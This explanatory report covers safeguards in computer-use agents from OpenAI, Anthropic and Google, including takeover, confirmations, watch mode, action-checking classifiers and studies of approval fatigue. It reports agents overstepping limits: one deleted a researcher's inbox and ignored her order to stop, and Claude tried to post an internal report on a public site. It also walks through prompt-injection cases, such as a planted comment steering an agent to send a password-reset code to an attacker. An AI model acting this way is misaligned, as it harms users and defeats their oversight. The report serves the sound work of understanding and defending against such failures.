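# Confirmation, takeover and site-blocking safeguards in computer-use products and in computer-use APIs

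## What is a computer-use agent, and how does a product differ from an API?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or a desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A user asks it to order groceries, book a table or tidy a mailbox, and the agent uses the same buttons, menus and forms the user would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offer this ability in two forms. A first-party product is a finished agent that the company itself offers to users. A computer-use API is a programming interface through which a developer's software sends screenshots to the model and receives proposed actions.

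A computer-use product and an API can use the same model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-6.1 Terra to developers on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* list the same model's release in ChatGPT Work, the company's current agent product. The software around the model differs, and many of the safeguards are part of that software. A product typically asks the user before taking a consequential step, hands control to the user when a site requires a password, and avoids certain websites. Software built on the API has these safeguards to the extent that its developer implemented them, with some help from the provider.

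### From task to click

In a computer-use agent, the model receives a screenshot and proposes the next action, and separate software carries it out. Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, describes the process as a loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's task and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click or a keystroke, with a short statement of its purpose. The application carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or something stops it.

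In Google's example, a model asked to find a flight to Hawaii proposes a click at position 450 across and 120 down to select the search box. These coordinates refer to a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so on a screen 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the application has to convert them and click at 648 across and 108 down. Anthropic taught its model Claude to work out where to click by counting pixels, which its *Developing a computer use model* describes as critical to accurate clicking.

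OpenAI's current developer guide shows a variant in which one reply contains several actions in order, such as clicking a search field and then typing a word. The reply has the status "completed", which means only that the model has finished writing it. The actions have not yet been carried out on the screen.

This interval between proposal and execution makes many safeguards possible, because software can inspect the proposed action, ask the user about it, or drop it. But the proposal is not always as simple as a click. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short program for the application to run, and one program can combine many actions with loops and conditions. An application that checks each reply before executing it must then judge a script, which seems much harder than judging a single click.

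The model also sees the screen only as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook. It can therefore miss brief events, such as a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

### Who owns which part

Three arrangements differ in who supplies the model, the software that runs the loop, the browser, and the accounts open in that browser.

| Part | Operator | Claude in Chrome | Computer-use API |
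|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | Anthropic | The provider |
| Software that runs the loop | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer |
| Browser or desktop | OpenAI, on a remote computer | The user | The developer, or a hosting company the developer hires |
| Signed-in accounts | Those the user opens in the remote browser | Those already open in the user's browser | Those the developer makes available |
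| Approval prompts | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer |

Operator was OpenAI's first agent of this kind, and it worked in a browser that OpenAI ran. A provider that runs both the model and the browser can pause the agent, refuse to load a site, or stop taking screenshots while the user types a password, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help article for Operator's successor, describes. Handing the browser over to the user in this way is called takeover. ChatGPT Work also has a browser that OpenAI runs, called the cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it has its own cookies and sessions, can't access the tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device, and keeps working after the user shuts the computer down. The drawback is that the user has to sign in to each site again.

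Claude in Chrome is an extension, a small program that the user adds to an ordinary Chrome browser. Anthropic writes the extension and decides when it must ask permission, but it runs on the user's machine and works with the user's accounts. Access to those accounts is much of the appeal. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* likewise directs users to OpenAI's own Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile, cookies or open tabs. This access is also dangerous, because an agent that goes wrong can reach whatever the user can reach. Employers may also set limits. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, administrators on business plans can restrict the sites the agent may visit, whatever the individual user has allowed.

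With an API, the developer's application controls the browser. OpenAI tells developers that their application is responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup, and Google likewise leaves the developer to set up a secure environment for the agent to run in. The provider can attach a warning to an action or decline to propose it, but it cannot prevent the application from clicking. It also may not know whether anyone is watching, since the same interface serves both a shopping assistant with a customer at the screen and a software test that runs unattended overnight.

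Some systems combine features of a product and an API. An important example is OpenAI's *Agents API*, in public beta since 10 September 2026, which runs the loop on OpenAI's servers. On 29 September, OpenAI added a browser that it hosts for developers. OpenAI can therefore run both the loop and the browser, while the developer's application still handles website approvals and sign-in.

### Four places for a safeguard

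The most basic place for a safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to refuse requests to order regulated chemicals, and its *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety work before the launch, shows an example of such a refusal. A safeguard trained into the model is present wherever the model is used.

Safeguards can also run on the provider's servers. There, a classifier, a separate model that labels a screenshot or a proposed action, can check the agent's work while it runs. Operator had one that looked for hostile instructions on the screen and paused the agent when it suspected some. One advantage of keeping the classifier separate was that OpenAI could update it within a day in response to a newly discovered attack.

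A sample program in OpenAI's developer guide illustrates the two remaining places, the application and the browser or virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one). The program's task is to reveal the pickup code for a parcel. The application accepts only screenshots and left clicks within the borders of a single control. It checks the position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the click was approved. The browser blocks every request for another page. A click in the wrong spot therefore produces an error, and if the application failed to catch one, the click still could not load a new site.

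Safeguards in training and on the provider's servers can apply to both product users and API developers, though not quite equally. A developer can rewrite the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task, and OpenAI warned in 2025 that this increases the potential for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Safeguards in the application and the browser come from whoever built those parts, which is the provider for a product like Operator and the developer for an API. An API developer may not have added any.

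Safeguards in these places also differ in reliability. Trained behaviour or a classifier works most of the time, while the parcel program's rule works every time for the clicks it covers, whatever the model proposes. But a developer can write such a rule only after deciding in advance which clicks the task needs, and nobody can do that for an errand like "find me a cheap flight". Open-ended tasks on the open web therefore seem to require some reliance on the model's judgement.

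### Misuse, mistakes and prompt injection

OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by asking who might be at fault: the user, the model or the website.

Misuse means the user intends the harm, for instance by setting an agent to send spam or commit fraud, whereas nobody intends the harm from an honest mistake. OpenAI ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took no more than a few minutes to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

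Prompt injection is text that someone places in a web page, email or file to make the agent follow someone other than its user. It is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of the screen as input, and may mistake an instruction on the screen for one from the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check a calendar and recent emails, then pick a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching restaurants, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's mailbox and send it to an attacker's site. The attack requires no mistake by the user and exploits only access that the agent needed for the task.

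Prompt injection and model mistakes overlap somewhat. OpenAI at one point introduces prompt injection as a category of model mistake, and in a sense it is one, since a model that ignored the planted text would do no harm. But the two call for different defences because an injection, unlike an ordinary mistake, comes from an attacker who can study the defences and keep trying until something gets through.

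A confirmation, where the agent pauses and acts only if the user approves the proposed step, is a good remedy for mistakes because the user can spot a wrong address and say no. It doesn't prevent misuse, because a fraudster will approve the fraud. Misuse has to be addressed by the model refusing and the provider monitoring accounts. A classifier for hostile text won't catch the agent's own mistakes, such as a wrongly dated reminder. Some safeguards do address more than one risk. OpenAI points out that confirmations also slow attackers down, since the user may have to approve the step the attacker wants.

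When OpenAI first offered Operator's model to developers, it judged that the API made all of these risks worse. The model was more likely to make mistakes outside the browser. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a full desktop, where Anthropic had put human skill at 70–75%. A successful prompt injection could do more damage on a local operating system than in a remote browser, and people could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. OpenAI has since shut down the model that earned that score, but the other two risks come from how the API is used and apply to better models too.

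### From Anthropic's beta to the products of late 2026

| Date | Release | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer-use beta, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | API |
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Product, in OpenAI's browser |
| 11 March 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | API |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Product, in OpenAI's browser |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Product, in the user's browser |
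| October 2025 | Gemini computer use | API |
| 21 October 2025 | Atlas, a browser from OpenAI with an agent mode | Product, on the user's device |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Product, in OpenAI's browser and on the user's desktop |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI-hosted browser in the Agents API | Mixed |

Google has added automatic browsing to Gemini in Chrome, the assistant in its browser, so it too now has a first-party product as well as an API.

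Few of the early product names are still in use. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator website. ChatGPT agent is no longer available either, and OpenAI directs its users to ChatGPT Work, which it launched with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI began winding down its Atlas browser, less than nine months after the launch date given in PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent*. OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as Atlas's last day, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*.

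The replacement at first lacked some of ChatGPT agent's abilities. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop at the login, and the user could not take over. This single report is consistent with an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, in which OpenAI asked users to keep to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. OpenAI has since added sign-in and takeover. On the desktop, ChatGPT can also operate the user's own applications. On a Mac, the user must grant ChatGPT permission to record the screen and control the machine, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*.

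Anthropic now calls its extension Claude in Chrome. It is open to all paying subscribers. Using it directly in Chrome is still in beta, but the version that works through Claude Cowork and Claude Code, two of Anthropic's other agent products, is finished. Cowork can also use a browser built into the Claude desktop app, which has the same browsing capabilities and does not rely on the user's own browser, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

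The APIs have changed too. OpenAI (2026) added a generally available computer tool to its Java library on 5 March 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 July as the shutdown date for computer-use-preview. *OpenAI Computer Use Integration* confirms that requests to the old model no longer work; it is part of the documentation of Browserless, a company that rents out browsers for such agents. OpenAI's sample programs now use GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's guide covers Gemini 4 and the Gemini 3 family, and its examples use Gemini 3.8 Flash.

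## When must the user take over or keep watching?

Operator asked its user to take over at login forms, payment forms and CAPTCHAs. The user then typed and clicked directly in the remote browser and returned control afterwards. Users could also take over at any time, and Operator handed them control when it got stuck. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator did not collect or take screenshots of anything the user entered during a takeover.

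OpenAI's promise to switch off screenshots during a takeover helps only if the takeover happens. Switching them off is presumably a fixed rule in OpenAI's software, but the model was trained to ask for a takeover, and trained behaviour sometimes fails. The model can also type a password itself if it has one. In a test of the model without safeguards, OpenAI supplied an email address and password for a company that sells synthetic DNA, and the model reached the page for uploading an order in all ten attempts. A user who pastes a password into the chat gives it to the model. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to enter passwords during a takeover instead.

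### The password and the session

Takeover protects the user's password. If the model never receives the password, a prompt injection can't make the model repeat it, and it won't appear in the conversation history.

Takeover does not stop the agent from using the account once the user has signed in. The site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in, and the browser can then use the account without the password. The agent needs this logged-in session to do its work, but OpenAI warned users of ChatGPT agent that it also lets the agent read and share emails and files and change account settings. The password-reset attack described earlier needs only a logged-in mailbox, which is particularly risky to leave open because other sites send their reset codes there.

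Screenshots also resume once the user hands back control. In ChatGPT agent, these screenshots did not show the password, but they could well show the inbox it opened. They stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the conversation, and OpenAI then gave itself up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of staff and contractors could view them, for example to investigate abuse.

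ChatGPT agent kept cookies between sessions, as an ordinary browser does, so a login made for one task remained available for later ones. Operator users could delete all browsing data and sign out of every site with one button, but they had to remember to press it.

### Logged-out mode in Atlas

Atlas ran on the user's device, so the agent could start work already signed in to the user's accounts. OpenAI therefore offered a logged-out mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and was not signed in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. Without that approval, an agent that followed a planted instruction to search the user's mailbox could not get into it. The drawback is that many useful tasks need an account.

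Outside logged-out mode, the Atlas agent could act in accounts where the user was already logged in, but it had no access to saved passwords or autofill data, according to the help page that the blogger Simon Willison quoted at the time. It therefore could not use saved passwords to log in to other accounts.

Atlas has closed, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs Atlas users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The closest equivalent to logged-out mode in OpenAI's current products is the separate set of cookies in ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and in the desktop app's built-in browser.

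### Signing in to the cloud browser

When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it was effectively always logged out, and OpenAI told users that a task would stop if a site required a login or payment.

On 25 August, OpenAI added a sign-in form. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses while a separate model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. The user can then check the site's address, a preview of the form and the live page before entering a username, a password and, if necessary, a two-factor code. OpenAI says these credentials go directly to the remote browser, the model cannot see them, and ChatGPT does not store them.

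The phishing check deals with a risk that takeover creates. A user who takes over lands on a page the agent chose, and may trust it for that reason. An attacker who leads the agent to a fake login page could then get the user's password, even though the model never sees it.

The user can still take over the cloud browser, but now needs to do so mainly when the agent gets stuck. The user can also ask to take over at any time and receive a link that works on a phone or computer.

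The new form leaves the session as exposed as before. Later tasks can use the login until it expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* calls this the real problem, because the session cookie gives access to the account without the password or second factor, and it sits on a computer the user cannot see. The cloud browser exposes fewer accounts than the user's everyday browser would, but for longer than a single task requires. To end a session early, the user has to clear that site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

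### Agents in the user's own browser

Claude in Chrome often doesn't encounter a login page, because the user has already signed in. When it does, it is unclear whether Claude always refuses to fill in the page or sometimes does so with the user's approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data and bypassing CAPTCHAs, but it also lists entering sensitive information among the actions that require the user's confirmation.

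A user can avoid the question by connecting 1Password, a password manager. It fills in the login directly, without putting the password or any one-time code into Claude's context, the material the model works from. Like OpenAI's form, this hides the credential from Claude but still lets it use the logged-in session.

Anthropic makes no promise about screenshots like the one OpenAI made for Operator. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Users must set up this profile themselves, and it works as a partial logged-out mode.

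OpenAI's Chrome extension raises the same issue because it is designed to work with the user's existing sessions. OpenAI tells users to check which account is active before they let ChatGPT continue. The desktop app's built-in browser works more like Operator, in that ChatGPT waits while the user signs in. Users should enter credentials in the browser, never in the chat.

### At the checkout

A checkout involves both a secret card number and a decision to spend money. Takeover can protect only the card number. If the shop already has the number on file, nobody needs to type it, and the confirmation before the order goes through is what protects the user.

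| Agent | At a login page | At checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Asks the user to take over | Asks the user to take over for card details and to approve the order |
| ChatGPT agent | Pauses for the user to take over | Takeover for sensitive details, confirmation for high-impact actions |
| Atlas agent mode | Cannot use saved passwords | Cannot use autofill data |
| Cloud browser, July 2026 | Stops | Stops before payment |
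| Cloud browser, since 25 August 2026 | Shows a sign-in form to the user | Asks for confirmation in the chat before paying |
| Claude in Chrome | Leaves the password to the user or 1Password | Is barred from entering sensitive data |

The cloud browser cannot complete every transaction, and OpenAI warns that users may have to carry out the last step themselves.

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI introduced a different method, ChatGPT Wallet, for its dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations. The user saves a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The payment network then creates a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, according to ETV Bharat's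 *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

Wallet gives the agent much less power than a login does, because each approval covers one purchase that the user has just reviewed, while signing in opens the whole account until the session ends. Wallet is also much less widely available, because OpenAI is rolling it out gradually to adult Pro subscribers in the United States and some businesses reject such purchases. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists Delta, United Airlines and Amazon among them.

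### Watch mode

Takeover is for moments when the user has to type a secret. OpenAI thought the user should also supervise the rest of the task on email and financial sites, so Operator had a watch mode for them. In this mode, Operator paused automatically if the user became inactive or navigated away from the page, and the user could resume the task on returning.

OpenAI gave email as its example because the agent might inadvertently share sensitive information there. Watch mode also offered some protection against prompt injection. In OpenAI's tests, one seriously concerning attack still worked on the final model. A separate monitor caught it, and OpenAI noted that watch mode also covered the case. Watch mode was probably less necessary on financial sites, since OpenAI had trained Operator to refuse banking transactions.

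Activity on the page shows that the user is present, but it is only a rough measure of supervision. A user who scrolls now and then while thinking about something else would seem to pass, and the agent may click faster than the user can follow. Atlas paused on sites such as those of financial institutions to ensure that the user was watching. After its launch, Willison complained that the main defence against prompt injection appeared to be a user who carefully watched the agent at all times. This is slightly unfair, because Atlas also had a logged-out mode and barred the agent from downloading files or running code in the browser. But he was right that close watching is a lot to ask of people who use an agent to save themselves work.

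ChatGPT agent kept watch mode for certain sites. Developers using Operator's model through OpenAI's API received a `sensitive_domain` warning and had to arrange supervision themselves.

The cloud browser no longer seems to have watch mode. OpenAI does not list it among the current safeguards, and tasks can continue with the user's computer off. The agent stops for sign-ins, confirmations and missing information, but no longer stops when the user leaves. Users can choose to watch the agent work in the desktop app's built-in browser.

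Claude in Chrome asks for permission before it opens a financial site, and Anthropic describes no requirement that the user keep watching afterwards. Anthropic relies more on automatic screening. In the version of the side panel that runs through Claude Cowork, the software by default checks each action for risk and hidden instructions before Claude takes it, and blocks the action or stops if something looks unsafe. The user can choose to approve every action manually instead. Automatic screening avoids the lapses of attention that a person watching a screen can have, but the model that does the checking can make mistakes.

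### Running without the user

Every takeover uses some of the user's time. Soon after Operator's launch, Futurism complained that it kept stopping for usernames and passwords and handing back control when it got stuck. These interruptions are a nuisance for a user at the screen, but a task that runs at six in the morning stalls until the user wakes up.

OpenAI nevertheless let users of ChatGPT agent repeat a task daily, weekly or monthly. Persistent cookies made this more practical because a user could sign in once and the agent could reuse the session on later runs. The long-lived session that Notebookcheck criticises in the cloud browser also keeps the agent signed in between runs. If OpenAI deleted the cookies after every task, each scheduled run that needed an account would stop at the login page. This trade-off seems unavoidable as long as the agent works through ordinary website logins,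 though a provider could let users choose how long each login lasts.

Events such as a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel or activity on GitHub can also start scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work. Actions that require approval still pause for the user, according to the product's changelog, *ChatGPT Web* (2026). The pause matters more when an email can start the task, because a stranger can then start it by writing to the user.

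OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 as always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user connects the apps a dot needs and defines what it may do on its own. A dot can find a sweater or a hotel while the user sleeps, but it has to wait for a face or fingerprint scan before paying through Wallet. OpenAI expects to relax this requirement eventually. According to ETV Bharat, users would approve purchases in advance, within limits such as a spending cap, certain types of goods or a period of time. They would then no longer see each order before the agent pays, and a mistake or a successful prompt injection could cost as much as the limits allow.

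## When does a product ask before acting?

A confirmation protects the user only if it appears before the action that needs it. In some products, the developer has trained the main model to decide when to ask. In others, the interface follows a fixed rule, or a second model checks each proposed action and refers only some to the user. These methods differ most when a web page has fooled the main model.

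### Training the model to ask

OpenAI trained the models behind Operator and ChatGPT agent to ask before taking some actions. It first ranked actions by how much harm they could cause and how hard they would be to reverse, then trained Operator to ask before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In one example, a user tells Operator to delete every GitHub notification from a Gmail account. Operator selects the emails, then asks whether to delete them.

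A trained model can recognise a purchase on a shopping site it has never seen, so developers don't have to list every button that might trigger a payment. But in OpenAI's tests, Operator asked for confirmation at only 92% of the steps where it should have.

Some outside evidence suggests this training makes a difference. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, which are deceptive page designs such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Operator stopped to ask the user on five of the patterns, and Claude's computer-use agent did so on four. The other four agents, which were general-purpose models connected to a browser through a framework called Browser Use, never asked.

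If an attacker's page fools the model that is supposed to ask for confirmation, the model may not ask. Before Anthropic piloted its Chrome extension, it tested Claude with an email claiming that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. Claude deleted the user's mail without confirmation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

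The confirmation question may also be misleading. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user tells Operator to check email, and the inbox contains a planted message with instructions to take a survey. Operator asks whether to proceed with the survey, which it describes as one "that you requested me to complete", although the user had asked it only to check the mail. OpenAI counts this as a successful defence, and it is one if the user notices the discrepancy. But the user has to judge the action from the model's description, and the model seems to have partly mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's.

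A user's instruction to ask first does not guarantee that an agent will, any more than training does. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

### Asking by rule

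Claude in Chrome can follow a set rule for when to ask before acting. Users choose one of three permission modes from a menu in the browser side panel where they talk to Claude. Anthropic has renamed two of the modes.

| Present name | Former name | Who approves an ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve (Manual) | Ask before acting | The user |
| Automatically approve (Auto) | – | An automated check, which can block the action or ask the user |
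| Skip all approvals (Skip) | Act without asking | Nobody |

Manual works differently in the older and newer side panels. In the older, "classic" panel, Claude first writes a plan listing the websites it will visit and the approach it will take. The user can approve the plan or ask for changes. After approval, Claude works on its own within the plan and asks again before using a website that isn't on it. The newer panel, which runs through Claude Cowork, doesn't use a plan. Claude may ask a question or two about the task, then requests approval before each action. The user can choose "Allow all for this website", "Allow this time only" or "Deny".

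When a user allows all actions on a website, Claude stops asking before most of them. It must still ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information into a page, or granting an authorisation, which Anthropic calls protected actions. Anthropic has a second list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode, even Skip. This list also includes authorisations and sensitive information, but it adds changes to the permission settings and leaves out downloads. Claude can therefore presumably download files in Skip without asking, except from untrusted sources, since Anthropic prohibits those downloads in all modes.

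A rule of this kind is more reliable than training when a page misleads Claude. The page may lead Claude to visit a new website, but the software will still show the prompt. The rule is weaker on websites where the user has already allowed everything. A misled Claude can take many actions in a row there, and Anthropic advises users to grant this permission only to sites they completely trust. Even a trustworthy site can expose Claude to an attack, since a webmail service may display an email from an attacker. Neither of Anthropic's lists includes sending a message, although the text that Claude types into it might count as sensitive information.

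Some rules are also easier to apply than others. Software can detect that Claude is about to open a new website, but deciding whether text is sensitive takes judgement, presumably by a model, which can get it wrong.

Google uses both rules and training to make Chrome's agent ask before acting. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites, that the agent may enter only after the user confirms. The user must also confirm before Chrome signs in with a password from Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to that password. The commitment is weaker for purchases, messages and other consequential steps, where Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

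### Checking each action with a second model

Chrome also has a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads web pages and proposes an action. The critic then checks whether the action serves the user's goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and gives the main model feedback for revising its plan. If the failures continue, the main model can return control to the user.

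The critic is useful against prompt injection because, as Parker explains, it receives only metadata about the proposed action, so text on a web page cannot directly influence it. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt and a planted review leads the main model to propose opening the user's mailbox. The critic should detect that opening a mailbox is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. An attack that stays close to the task would be harder to catch. If the review leads the main model to choose one seller's overpriced shirt, the proposed action still fits the request, because it puts a T-shirt in the basket.

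Anthropic designed a similar check for Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages Claude has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also meant that the system missed more dangerous actions. The full system let through 17% of the 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went further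 than the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve actions.

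Anthropic scans incoming content for hostile instructions and warns Claude when it finds any. If a page escapes that scan and fools Claude Code's main model, the attack still fails unless the classifier classifies the resulting action as both safe and wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that this can happen.

The check in Claude in Chrome appears to be less isolated from the page, since Anthropic tells users that the check has access to the latest screenshot. This is understandable because a click at a pair of coordinates means little without a picture of the screen, whereas a command in Claude Code often makes its purpose clear. But the screenshot may contain the same planted text that fooled Claude. Google instead accepts the disadvantage of giving its critic less context for its decision.

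### From asking to automatic approval

When Anthropic began piloting its Chrome extension in August 2025, asking users for permission was a central safeguard. SiliconANGLE reported that users gave Claude access site by site, and that Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data.

Automatic approval came from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments, because the classifier might still allow some risky actions. In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change, and an update of 22 October extends it to new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans from the following week.

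Claude in Chrome also changed in August. At the start of the month, Anthropic's guide listed the three modes without naming a default. By the end, Anthropic had named Auto the default in the Cowork side panel. Max and Team subscribers have that panel, and Anthropic is extending it to Pro. Enterprise customers keep the classic panel until an administrator enables Cowork in the cloud. A user who switches to Manual stays in Manual in later sessions.

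Anthropic has also tightened the rule on purchases. In the pilot, Claude could make a purchase if the user confirmed it, but Anthropic now prohibits purchases in every mode.

When Google added a second model, the critic, to screen actions, it still required users to approve the most serious ones. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says Chrome's automatic browsing stops for explicit human approval before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email.

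### Do people read the prompts?

The main argument for automatic approval is that people click "approve" without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, consider it a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire users out with approval prompts.

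Claude Code users approve nearly every command the product asks about. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% at one point and 97% in August 2026. The high rate is, on its own, weak evidence that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve them too.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission prompt partway through. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other prompts.

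The 13.6% is open to doubt because the testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to justify a change it was making to its product. But low stakes would have made people careless from the beginning, so fatigue more easily explains why refusals fell as the session went on.

Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to decide, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

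All of this concerns code and files, whereas a person supervising a browser agent sees more familiar actions and fewer prompts. Tang and colleagues studied this kind of supervision in a second experiment, with 22 people. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip to show disagreement. The researchers did not tell them that the websites contained dark patterns. When Operator explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do.

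Supervised runs avoided the deception more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 patterns, equally often on four, and less often on two. Only about 11 people worked on each pattern in each condition, so small differences mean little.

Supervised runs did worse on the five patterns that had made Operator stop and ask in the first experiment. They avoided the deception between 25% and 82% of the time on these patterns, compared with at least 90% on each of the other 11. One site required the user to register unnecessarily, and most participants accepted this because they regarded registration as normal. People working alone also did worst on these five patterns, so Operator was handing over the decisions that people found hardest. They still did better with Operator than without it on four of the five.

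Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. When one revisited a site, he said he would not have chosen the item he had just let Operator choose.

Yan tested approval prompts on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

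A second group saw only the ten actions that a separate model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. This group still blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so even perfect detection achieves little if the user then approves the action.

Some approvals in Yan's study were sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would probably welcome. But 35% let it read private messages, which is harder to explain.

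Yan's first group approved about 40% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. One possible reason is that Yan described each action in plain language. Another is that Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and enough of the actions were questionable to give them reason to stay alert. Real agents presumably misbehave much less often, which makes them safer but makes it harder for users to keep paying attention.

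In a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. The confirmation prompt itself may contribute to the problem, because it always presents the agent's decision first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to anchoring, the tendency of people to agree with a system's decision when they see it before making their own.

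Showing users more information does not reliably help them catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft computer-use agent that lets users edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. In the first study, ten of 12 completed attempts to compare the price of aquarium passes and daily tickets ended with a wrong answer. One participant ordering a pizza believed a log entry that three items were in the basket, although the browser showed two.

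The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants using it found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These participants were checking the agent's finished answer rather than approving a step in advance. A person approving a step relies on the same kind of information but usually has less time to study it.

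### Fewer and later prompts

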